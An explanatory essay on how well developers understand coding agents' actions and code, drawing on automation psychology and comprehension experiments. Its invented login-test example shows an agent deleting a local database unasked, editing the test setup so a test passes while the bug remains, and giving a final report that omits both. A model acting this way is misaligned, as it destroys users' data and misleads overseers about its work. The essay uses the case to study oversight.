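# How well developers understand what coding agents do, and what this means for adoption

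## What a coding agent does and what there is to understand

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that does programming work for a developer. The developer types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent plans steps, edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results with little further input. The developer does not have to watch the steps, and many of them leave no mark in the finished code. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents, listed "ensuring users adequately understand agent behaviors" among the challenges for broader adoption. The phrase can mean several things, because an agent's work has several parts and developers need to understand it for different purposes.

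### From instruction to final report

A coding agent combines a language model, which can only produce text, with an ordinary program, called the harness, that sends text to the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's instruction and a good deal of text the developer did not type: OpenAI's own instructions for the model, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and any project instructions on the machine. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until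 the model replies without a tool call. That reply is the final report, and control returns to the developer.

Each tool call is one action: reading a file, editing it, running a command or calling an outside service. A plan may come before the first action. Codex has a tool for writing and updating a task plan, and Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing source files. But Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that each action depends on the result of the last one. Even a developer who has approved a plan therefore does not know every action in advance.

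Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on Claude Code gives the example of an agent told to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. It ends with one sentence, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." As Bolin points out, that message is only part of the agent's output. The main output is often the code it leaves on the developer's machine.

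With a copilot, the developer makes the changes. A copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code or answers questions in a chat window. The developer accepts a suggestion or pastes it in, then runs the tests and sees what they print. None of this guarantees careful reading. It does mean that the developer knows which steps happened, having taken them, and with an agent that knowledge no longer comes free. (The words describe ways of working more than products. GitHub offers both a code-completing Copilot and a command-line agent under the same name.)

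### An invented example: the failing login test

Suppose a developer maintains a small Python web application. An automated test that checks whether a registered user can log in has started to fail, and the developer asks an agent to fix it.

The agent runs the tests. The error message shows that the application issues a login token, the string that proves a user has logged in, and immediately treats it as expired. The agent reads 14 files and finds that the token code compares times from two different time zones. It installs a time-zone package and edits the token code to use it. The second test run fails because the developer's local database still holds times in the old format, so the agent resets the database, deleting its contents and rebuilding empty tables. The third run fails in the login code, and the agent edits that too. The fourth run fails because the token still expires one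 hour early and the sample user's token lasts only an hour. The agent edits the test's setup file so that the sample token lasts a day. The fifth run passes. The agent then reports: "The login test failed because of a time-zone error. I fixed it, and all tests pass."

That makes 24 actions. Most developers would turn first to the diff, the line-by-line display of what changed in the code.

| Action | Times | In the diff? | Where else a developer could find it |
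|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 14 | No | Action log |
| Editing a file | 3 | Yes | Action log; partly in the final report |
| Installing a package | 1 | Only the line of code that loads it | Action log; the machine itself |
| Resetting the local database | 1 | No | Action log; the emptied database |
| Running the tests | 5 | No | Action log; the last result in the final report |

The package is a borderline case. Python's standard installer, pip, installs a package without adding it to the project's list of required packages, so a colleague who fetches the new code will get an error until someone adds it. npm, the usual installer for JavaScript projects, normally adds the package to the list itself, and the diff would show that change.

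Undoing the work has similar limits. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it and can restore the old version. But according to Anthropic, the snapshots do not cover files modified by shell commands, and they usually leave out edits by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task. Claude Code also cannot take snapshots of remote databases, outside services or deployments. In the example, rewinding would restore the three edited files, but the package would stay, and if the developer had entered a dozen test accounts by hand, those would still be gone.

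### Why sessions are long

Twenty-four actions after one instruction is above average but not unusual. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, one continuous stretch of work between a developer and an agent, the developer gave about four instructions. Each instruction led to an average of around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, and sometimes to over 100 actions. Anthropic also had a model read the transcripts and attribute each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. These percentages are approximate because they depend on the model's reading, but the gap between them is wide.

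In early 2026, coding agents usually worked for only a short time without interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median stretch of about 45 seconds. The growth was among the longest stretches, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Models have become more capable since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic states on its product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. This is the maker's description of what the model can do, and it isn't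 evidence of how most developers use it.

These running times are easy to confuse with the "time horizon" that METR publishes for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so within a few hours a developer may have changes to read that would have taken a person a day to make.

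### What a developer can look at

Besides the diff, a developer can read the action log, which records the agent's actions and what each returned. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a text file on the developer's machine. For the login test, this file would include the contents of all 14 files the agent read, in a format that suits programs better than people. It is the fullest record available, but it has gaps. If the agent runs a script to reset the database, the log contains only the command and whatever the script printed, which may be a single word. When the main agent uses subagents, it gets back only a summary of what each one did.

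The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working out what to do. Developers can't always read it. Bolin shows that Codex receives a readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted part, and Anthropic makes displaying the text a setting in its software kit for building on Claude Code. In the example, the trace is the most likely place to find out why the agent gave the sample token a longer lifetime.

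A permission prompt is a request for the developer to allow or refuse one action before it happens. The developer's answer is an action approval. This is separate from code review, in which someone reads and judges proposed code before accepting it. The number of prompts depends on a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, a prompt appears before file edits and shell commands, so the example could produce ten prompts: three for edits, one for the package, one for the database and five for test runs. If the developer allows edits automatically, seven remain. In the mode that is now Anthropic's default for interactive terminal use, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, so the developer might see no prompts. Refusing a prompt stops that one action. The model receives a message about the refusal and typically tries another approach or reports that it could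 not continue.

The test result is quick to read but covers only what the tests check. In the example, it is weaker evidence than it looks because the agent changed the test's setup before the run that passed. The final report is the shortest item and takes the least effort to read, but in the example it omits the database, the package and the edit to the test.

Colleagues usually have less information than the developer who gave the instruction. They receive a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others review before merging it into the project. The pull request contains the diff, a description and often automated test results, but normally no action log.

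Developers mostly depend on these records to understand what an agent did. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that they build their understanding of agents from changes, logs, reasoning traces and outputs. Activity behind the scenes is less clear to them. One interviewee found it hard to understand what an agent had done from the final result alone. Another said that nobody can really perceive what subagents are doing.

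### Four things to understand

A developer may not know which actions the agent took, but anyone with the action log can find out by reading through it. For example, they could see that the agent reset the database once and ran the tests five times.

The reasons for those actions are harder to establish. The agent was partly reacting to earlier results, such as the error about old time formats that came before the reset. It may also have been influenced by text that the developer never wrote or has forgotten. Anthropic warns that Claude Code adds its own reminders to the conversation, so the agent may follow a rule that the user did not set. The agent also loads project instructions and notes saved from earlier sessions. In a long session, the harness condenses the conversation to make room, and detailed instructions from the beginning can be lost. A developer who asked at the start to keep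 the test accounts might then find no reason why the agent deleted them.

The question of what the new code does is about the program, whoever wrote it. To answer it for the login test, the developer has to read the token code and work out how it behaves with real users, including in cases that no test covers. In the invented application, real tokens last eight hours, so the remaining one-hour error will log users out after seven.

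Finally, the agent may have changed things outside the code. The developer's machine now has a new package and an empty database. An agent with access to other systems could also have changed a cloud setting or sent a message.

A developer can know one of these without knowing the others. One who watched all 24 actions scroll past may be unable to explain how the token code handles time zones. Another may study the three edited files until every line makes sense, yet not learn about the missing accounts until the following week.

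### How much understanding is adequate

Anthropic advises users to treat Claude Code like a capable colleague by giving it context and direction and letting it work out which files to read and which commands to run. On this view, a developer only needs to know the aim and be able to judge the result. That is probably enough for a script that someone will run once and throw away. But the login code will stay in use, and how much the developer needs to understand about it depends on what they have to do next.

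To decide whether to approve the database reset, the developer needs to know only what the command deletes, whether it would run on the local database or the live one, whether anyone can rebuild the contents, and whether the task requires the reset. But the developer needs to know this before the command runs, often with only the command itself to go on.

To catch a mistake, a developer needs some idea of what a correct fix would look like. The diff shows the edit to the setup file, but a reader who does not ask why a time-zone repair needs a longer-lived sample token will pass over it. Anthropic argues that effective oversight, meaning everything a developer does to direct, watch, check and correct an agent, depends on being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action. That standard seems reasonable for long sessions, where approving each step soon becomes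 impractical. But the developer must still recognise when to intervene, and the reset may take only a second.

To extend the code, a developer needs a working understanding of how its parts fit together. Suppose the next task is to let users stay logged in for a month. The developer has to know where the application sets a token's lifetime, which other parts read it, and why the agent added a package for something the old code did without one. A developer who asks an agent to make this change still needs to understand enough of the code to give a sensible instruction and judge the result.

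Being responsible for the code in production requires the most understanding. When customers complain that the site logs them out early, someone has to trace the complaint to the token code, decide whether to go back to the old version, and know what else that would undo. By then the session with the agent may be months old, and the person on call may be a colleague who saw only the pull request. Developers have always relied on code they never read, such as libraries, but a popular library has maintainers and many users who report its faults. The agent wrote this token code for one application, so if nobody on the team understands it, there is no one else to ask.

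## What theories of automation and program comprehension predict

Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines, mostly pilots and industrial plant operators, decades before coding agents existed. Their research applies mainly to whether a developer knows what an agent is doing. Research on programming examines what someone has to know about a program to change it safely, so it applies to the code an agent has written.

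### Operators who no longer operate

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described engineers who automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires knowledge of the process, which people gain by acting and seeing the results, and recall well only if they use it often. It also requires a sense of what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that sense, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

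Monitoring an automatic system is difficult too. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Operators also monitor poorly once a system has run acceptably for a long time. Asking them to monitor is illogical as well, because a company installs the system to make better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task" and concluded that the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

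Not all of this applies to coding. Agents in early 2026 typically worked for less than a minute without interruption, and an action log is busier than the displays in vigilance experiments. A developer can also take time over a diff, because it doesn't change in the meantime, and Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Monitoring an agent's actions is more like monitoring a plant, because a developer has to notice something like a database reset before it runs.

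Engineers call this way of working supervisory control, in which a person instructs a computer from time to time and the computer controls the process directly. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) distinguished the supervisor from the monitor, who waits for a critical event, and from the passive information processor, who accepts or rejects what another controller does. A developer is a supervisor when setting a goal and revising the agent's plan, but is closer to a passive information processor when answering permission prompts. Kaber and Endsley considered people poorly suited to all three roles.

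Their explanation is that people outside the control loop lose situation awareness, which consists of noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the login example, to save the hand-entered test accounts, a developer would have to notice the reset command, understand that it applies to the database containing those accounts, and anticipate that they will disappear.

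Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the idea by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lower awareness. How much awareness people lost also depended heavily on how much control they kept.

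The effects of automation depend on which part of the work the machine takes over. Kaber and Endsley divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and defined ten levels of automation according to whether the person, the computer or both did each part. They had 30 students try to eliminate boxes moving across a screen before they reached the centre. The students eliminated the most boxes when the computer helped to implement their choices but left the strategy to them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), a study of such levels, found that automating implementation helped in normal operation but harmed recovery when the automation failed. Situation awareness, however, was higher when the selection of options was automated. So giving up control does not always reduce awareness, perhaps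 because it can free attention for the overall picture. A coding agent takes over implementation and also makes most of the decisions about how to do the work.

Bainbridge also described how automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, a problem that fits coding agents well. Kaber and Endsley gave the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot corrected for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not know the engine was failing until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Similarly, the longer-lived sample token in the login example made the test pass while the one-hour error remained.

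### Trust, misuse and disuse

A developer who cannot watch everything an agent does has to decide how much to rely on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour that may follow from trust, but it can also occur without it, as when a developer accepts a change they distrust because they have no time to read it.

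People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See, using Parasuraman and Riley's terms, call inappropriate reliance on automation "misuse" and rejecting automation that could do the job "disuse." The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

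Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, and it also needs to be specific to the task. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's tasks are small edits and the rest are database changes. If it succeeds on 95% of the small edits and 60% of the database changes, its overall success rate is about 92%. A developer who expects it to succeed 92% of the time on everything is right on average but far too confident about database changes, where a mistake may do the most harm.

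Lee and See grouped the grounds for trust in automation into performance (what it has achieved), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers intended it to do). A developer who sees only finished changes and passing tests must judge an agent mostly on performance. According to Lee and See, trust that rests on only one of these grounds can be volatile. One bad failure might therefore make such a developer distrust the agent altogether. Poor understanding can affect adoption in either direction, leading people to use an agent too much or too little.

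A good record also makes people less watchful. Kaber and Endsley noted that complacency, meaning trust that a computer will work flawlessly, usually occurs with highly reliable automation. Character alone does not seem to explain complacency. Lee and See discussed an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. They suggested that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence.

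Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If an agent makes a serious error in 10% of tasks and the developer catches 80% of those errors, 2% of tasks end with an uncaught error. With a better agent that makes a serious error in only 2% of tasks, the developer could stop checking and the rate of uncaught errors would be the same. Evidence that developers check less therefore doesn't by itself show that they are making a mistake. Checking less could still be a mistake, because the better agent's remaining errors may be harder to spot or more harmful, and developers may give it more tasks or riskier ones.

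### Why people stop reading prompts

Habituation is a decline in someone's response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. A developer may read the first few permission prompts word for word, find them harmless and approve them. After dozens more, the developer approves each prompt as soon as it appears, hardly taking in the command. This can happen even to someone who intends to read every prompt. Bainbridge described something similar in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but operators could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

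Developers are likely to become habituated to permission prompts because the prompts look alike and usually deserve the same answer. In the login example, a developer who allowed edits automatically would still see seven prompts, or 70 a day if they ran ten such tasks. If one prompt in 700 were for a harmful action, the developer would see one about every ten working days, after hundreds of harmless prompts.

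A developer might also skip prompts on purpose. Reading 700 prompts at ten seconds each takes almost two hours. If the only harmful command among them would take half an hour to undo, skipping the prompts saves time overall, but reading them is worth two hours if that command would delete irreplaceable customer data. Someone who skims for this reason should slow down at a command that looks dangerous, whereas a habituated person may approve it like the rest. Habituation should also weaken when the prompt's appearance changes. Either behavior could produce a high approval rate, and so could careful reading if most requests deserve approval.

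### The programmer's theory of the program

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person with a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how its parts relate to the real-world activity it supports, say why each part is as it is, and see how best to change the program to meet a new demand. Naur held that documentation can never fully convey this theory.

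One of Naur's cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. One group of programmers wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it. The first group gave them the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice. In several major cases, the second group still proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and would have destroyed the simplicity of its design. The first group spotted these problems at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

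Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program continues to run. He argued that a new team cannot revive it from documentation alone and would usually do better to solve the problem afresh. On this view, code that an agent wrote and nobody studied is dead from the day a team merges it. Naur drew on only a few cases that he had seen or heard about from people involved, which is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. The prediction about agents requires only the weaker claim that people learn more about a program by building it than by reading the finished code.

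Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) offered a possible reason for this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. People who wrote a piece of code can compare it with their memory of what they wrote and why, while people who have never seen it must trace it step by step and judge it against a description. Someone who prompted a model for the code probably falls in between, because they judged and integrated the output but didn't construct it.

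In the 1980s the psychologist Nancy Pennington studied how professional programmers read code and distinguished two mental models. One represents the code itself, including which operations run and in what order. The other represents what the program does in terms of the problem it solves, such as who may log in and for how long. Programmers need to connect the two to predict how an edit will affect a user. Someone working with an agent could develop the second model by trying out the application while barely developing the first. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in a small experiment, where people using an agent checked the running application and people using a copilot read the code.

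### Cognitive debt

Naur's concern is now called cognitive debt. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes it from technical debt, the future cost of poorly built code, and from intent debt, the lack of any record of a system's goals and the reasons for its design. Technical debt is in the code and intent debt is in the documents, while cognitive debt is a gap in developers' understanding of the system. Storey treats cognitive debt as a property of the whole team.

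The article begins with a student team whose progress stopped in week eight because simple changes kept breaking other parts of the product. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should fit together. The story illustrates the idea well, but it does not show that AI caused the trouble, since teams could lose track of their own designs long before AI wrote any code. Storey argues that writing code, even messy code, forces a developer to build at least a partial mental model, and that accepting generated code does not.

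Storey distinguishes cognitive offloading, which means giving a tool a specific job such as checking spelling, from cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Delegation is normal, and developers lose little understanding when they ask an agent to rename a variable in 50 files. But if they accept a new login design without considering it, they miss the chance to learn how logins work.

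*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader working definition of cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between the understanding available to a person or team and the understanding that their current or future work requires. The debt can therefore grow because people forget or never learn how the software works, or because the work comes to require more understanding. For example, a script that its owner doesn't understand creates almost no debt if it will be deleted tomorrow, but a good deal if the company decides to run its payroll with it.

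Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found a common complaint that the debt builds up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. The writers chose to write about the subject, so their accounts cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. The accounts do suggest that missing understanding should show up when someone has to explain, repair or change the code. A study that measures only whether the first version works would not detect it.

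Definitions also affect what counts as evidence. Storey's later paper, *Cognitive Tours* (2026), describes a team in which nobody can say with confidence how the software works or what a change to it would affect. A quiz given to one developer cannot establish that, because a teammate may know the answers. Oertel and colleagues define individual cognitive debt as a person's insufficient comprehension for a specific task. Their participants found more planted errors in code they had written than in code they had generated. An experiment can measure individual debt directly, but it doesn't show whether the team as a whole is in difficulty.

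### Whether tests could replace understanding

Developers already rely on a lot of code they don't fully understand. Hardly anyone reads the machine instructions a compiler produces. Developers call libraries they have never opened and approve colleagues' work without studying every line. Storey acknowledges that software development has never required one person to understand an entire system. If a team can state what the software should do and test that it does so, perhaps people can stop reading source code, much as they stopped reading machine instructions.

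There is a good case for relying on automatic checks, because human review is slow and people get tired, while a test suite can run after every change. Bainbridge's argument about monitoring also supports automatic checks, since a computer can apply exact rules faster and more consistently than a person can. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues argues that developers need not trust a model's output when they can check it against the specification. Agents also make code faster to replace. If an agent can rebuild a faulty component in an hour, the team may have little reason to spend a day studying the old one.

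But a programming language's definition determines what a valid program means, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning. The instruction "Fix the failing login test" leaves far more open, because either correcting the time calculation or giving the sample token a longer life would make the test pass. An agent has to guess which changes the developer would accept. Making its output repeatable would not solve this, because it could make the same wrong guess every time.

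The compiler comparison works well where a team can specify clearly what the code should do. A function that converts dates from one format to another, for example, has clear right answers, and a computer can check thousands of them. Much application code is harder to specify because people discover what they want while they are building it. A specification that settled every question in advance would be almost as detailed as a program, and someone would have to understand it. In Pennington's terms, good tests might let a team manage with a weaker model of the code, but the team would still need a model of what the program is supposed to do.

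With a compiler, developers keep the source code, edit it and recompile, but with an agent they usually keep the generated code and make the next change to that. The original request may be buried in an old session. A team could instead maintain a detailed specification and regenerate the code from it, which would be much closer to compiling.

Tests can also mislead. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers treating test results as guarantees of correct code, although earlier research had identified broken patches that pass their tests. Tests of the code don't cover everything the agent did while working. The login test would pass even if the developer's hand-entered accounts no longer existed. Developers have to ask what else an agent did while it was running, which they rarely have to do with a compiler.

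A colleague is a better comparison in one respect, since colleagues also have to interpret loose requests. But a reviewer who skims a colleague's change assumes the colleague understands it, and one practitioner quoted by Tavantzis et al. warns that with AI, "that assumption is no longer safe." A colleague can also usually explain the change a month later, whereas the knowledge in an agent's session may disappear when the session ends. This difference is one of degree, because colleagues leave and forget things, and a team can save an agent's log. A new agent can also read the code and explain it, but it may invent the earlier agent's reasons for a choice.

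### The predictions

These theories lead to three predictions about coding agents:

- Developers who construct less of the code will understand less of it. Even if the code works equally well, they will be worse at explaining it, finding faults in it and changing it.
- Developers will watch an agent less closely after it has worked reliably for some time, and will become more likely to miss a given error when one occurs.
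- Developers who see frequent, similar permission prompts will read each one less carefully, including the rare prompt that they should refuse.

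## Experiments on how well developers understand the resulting code

Experimenters have mostly tested the first of these predictions, that developers who write less of their code will understand less of it. They give participants a programming task, vary how much of the code an AI writes, and then measure what the participants know about the resulting code.

### Ways of measuring comprehension

Researchers used to judge whether developers understood code by whether they could complete tasks with it. A developer who fixed a bug in an unfamiliar program, for example, had presumably worked out how that part of the program ran. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a developer hands the work to an AI assistant, success and speed increasingly reflect how good the assistant is. Experimenters therefore need to measure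 the developer's understanding separately, and they have tried several ways of doing so.

A self-rating is the easiest measure to collect. In the login example, the developer would rate their understanding of the new token code from one to five. People can misjudge this, especially if they don't know what they have missed. A quiz has right and wrong answers, but what it tests depends on the questions. Asking which functions a file contains mainly tests memory, while asking what would happen if a certain line were missing tests whether the person can reason about the code.

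Experimenters can also plant errors in the code and count how many the developer finds, which is close to what code review requires. They can ask the developer to extend the code without the AI, which resembles real maintenance, but the result depends partly on how good the original code was. They can also ask the developer to explain or sketch how the parts fit together, but someone then has to grade the answer.

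In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot as an agent on an unfamiliar web application. They graded how well each developer explained their own approach and progress, and separately how well they explained the solution, checking the second explanation against the code the developer had submitted. Test results and understanding of the solution agreed for eight of the ten. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and one passed few but explained it well. This shows that passing tests is an unreliable sign of understanding, but without a comparison group, the study can't show how agents affect understanding. The grade for approach and progress also didn't test whether developers knew which commands the agent had run.

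### An agent compared with a copilot

In the spring of 2025, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes on one task with Copilot and 40 minutes on another with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order. Both tasks were of the same type: answering a research question with data from the web, adding a feature to an existing project, or fixing a bug in one. The researchers chose tasks that agents had failed to solve on their own.

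With Copilot, 5 out of 20 students (25%) produced a correct solution, and with the agent 12 out of 20 (60%) did. Among those who succeeded, the average time a student spent on the task was 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent, excluding the time the agent spent working. Including that time, the average with the agent was 27.9 minutes, so the agent reduced the students' effort but not the total time. The comparison of times is rough, because it covers only 5 students with Copilot and 12 with the agent, and the two groups may have had different mixes of tasks.

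In a survey after both sessions, the students rated their own understanding, and 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. If students in general leaned neither way, a result at least this lopsided would still occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which is above the 5% cutoff researchers usually use.

The students' comments support the rating. One wrote that the agent's output "seemed kind of hidden," and another asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. These comments concern the agent's actions as much as its code, and the survey question did not separate the two. The students knew Copilot well and were using the agent for the first time, which could explain part of the difference.

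### Questions about one's own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured understanding directly. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with one of two AI tools, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The game was a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn. One group had an agent that edited their files, showed each edit for them to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other group had a chatbot that couldn't see their code, gave only generic snippets of a few lines, and refused to write the game for them. These students had to write the code themselves or adapt the snippets by hand.

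The students had up to 50 minutes and did not know that questions would follow. Agent users finished faster and met more of the 15 requirements. Everyone then answered up to 12 questions that another model had generated from their files. While answering, they could see only the code snippets included in the questions.

| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
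| Select the names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Pick your own snippet from two that do the same thing | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a snippet is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict what changing a snippet would do | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

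d = (average of chatbot users − average of agent users) / standard deviation

Chatbot users scored higher than agent users on the quiz as a whole, and the difference was large by the usual conventions (Cohen's d above 0.8). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means that the average chatbot user scored higher than about 79% of agent users.

The biggest gap was in recognising code, where agent users did little better than the 50% they would get by guessing. This gap is the weakest evidence about understanding, because people naturally recognise code they typed themselves. The 23-point gap in knowing what a snippet is for is more worrying, because a developer needs to know that before changing anything.

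Agent users predicted the effect of a change about as well as chatbot users did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people working with an agent still learn how the website behaves. In Pennington's terms, they had a model of what the program does and a weaker model of the code. This explanation fits better than their other suggestion, that the questions may have been too easy, because both groups got about a quarter of them wrong and chatbot users did worse on them than on any other type.

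There is an obvious objection to the quiz. Chatbot users had completed less of the game, and unfinished code might lead to easier questions. To check this, the researchers fitted a regression, which estimates how several factors relate to an outcome when considered together:

comprehension = β₀ + β₁ × tool + β₂ × background + β₃ × (tool × background) + β₄ × initial accuracy

Here "background" is the score on a web-programming quiz that everyone took beforehand, and "initial accuracy" is the share of the requirements a student's game met. Agent users still scored significantly lower than students whose games were equally accurate, which suggests that easier questions don't explain the gap. Adding initial accuracy to the regression raised the share of the variation in scores that it explained only from 40% to 42%. The check is imperfect because the tool affected accuracy. A student who met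 every requirement with the restricted chatbot was probably a stronger programmer than one who did so with the agent, and the background quiz can only partly correct for that.

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game. They had to let players win by taking all four corners, colour the symbols and add a reset button. Both groups used the restricted chatbot, so nobody could hand the work to an agent. Students who had used an agent earlier scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. The study therefore found no clear difference, but the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial one in either direction.

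A further model splits those 4 points into parts. Agent users gained 17.7 points by starting from a more complete game and lost 20.4 by understanding it less, and another 6.5 points came from neither route:

17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5 = 3.8

The split is less certain than the total because the researchers assigned the tools at random but couldn't do the same with comprehension. Some students may have scored well on both the quiz and the extension because they were diligent. The study therefore gives only indirect support to the prediction that people who construct less code will be worse at changing it. Agent users understood less but were about as good at extending a small program, probably because their programs worked better to begin with.

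Agent users' scores were also related to how they handled the edits. Six of them at least sometimes sent their next instruction without responding to the pending edits, which accepted those edits automatically. They averaged 62% on the quiz, compared with 78% for the seven who at least sometimes accepted edits file by file. But those seven had also done better on the background quiz (71% against 60%), and a student could be in both groups. The link remained when the researchers controlled for background, though they describe this analysis as exploratory. Students may also have stopped reading the edits because they had already lost track of the code. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot users, who averaged about 84% across the four question types.

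Agent users also had more code to understand. Their main program file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, partly because their games did more. Few developers would choose a chatbot as restricted as the one in this experiment. Ordinary copilots write whole functions on request. The experiment therefore compares delegating code with writing it, so the gap in understanding between agent users and ordinary copilot users may well be smaller.

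### Hunting for planted errors

Oertel and colleagues gave 35 people, some of them professional developers, three small Java tasks. Each person wrote one program alone and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and in what order. Once the programs had passed a set of tests, an experimenter planted four small errors in each, such as a minus in place of a plus. The participants then looked for the errors in their two programs and in a ready-made program for the third task, which contained five errors.

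| | Self-written | Chat-generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Average time to look for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

The chat saved 10 minutes and 10 seconds of writing and added 30 seconds to the later check, for a net saving of 9 minutes and 40 seconds. But participants also missed more errors in the chat-generated code, an average of 0.80 out of four compared with 0.46 in their own. To cancel that saving, each additional missed error would have to take about 28 minutes to deal with later (9 minutes 40 seconds divided by 0.34). Some bugs take far longer than that. However, four errors is unusually many for one short program, and with fewer errors to miss, the loss would be smaller. The chat therefore seems worth using for a task of this size.

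The difference between self-written and chat-generated code was also fairly modest. In seconds per error found, participants were about 22% faster with their own code than with chat-generated code (p = 0.043), and about 52% faster with chat-generated code than with unseen code. People evidently learn a good deal about the code by writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into a program.

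The test partly measured memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chat-generated code. They looked for the errors in the same session in which they had produced the code, so we don't know whether, after six months, they would have forgotten both programs equally or would still remember why they had designed their own the way they did.

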